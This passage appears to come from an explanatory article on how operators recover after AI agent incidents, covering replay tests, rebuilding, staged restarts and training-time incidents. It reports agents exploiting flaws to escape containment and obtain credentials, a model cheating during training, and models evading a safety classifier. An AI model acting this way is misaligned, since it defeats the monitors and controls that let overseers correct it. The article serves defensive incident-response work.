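The guidance recommends checking whether the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. National Law Review adds that the operator should rebuild from verified copies, fix or report the flaws the agent exploited, and confirm that monitors, logs, network lists, permissions and shutdown controls all work. The operator should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. A replay is a good minimum test, but OpenAI's mirror might have passed one on 6 July. The ticket company should also let the model look for new routes in a sealed copy of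 the environment, and redraw its access map to see whether one more flaw would let the agent out.

Incidents during training need extra care, because the model may have learned from what it did. Under the guidance, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after one of its models showed signs of cheating, and resumed from an earlier version. After the July incidents, the company modified its new classifier for training so as not to reward models for evading it.

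Anthropic also restarted in stages. It resumed its cyber evaluations and most training once the new measures were in place, but kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready. The ticket company can do the same by restarting one agent on one task, with an engineer watching, before it restarts the other seven. If nobody can explain how the agent obtained a credential or reached a system, the agent should stay off, because the company can't test a fix for a route it hasn't found.
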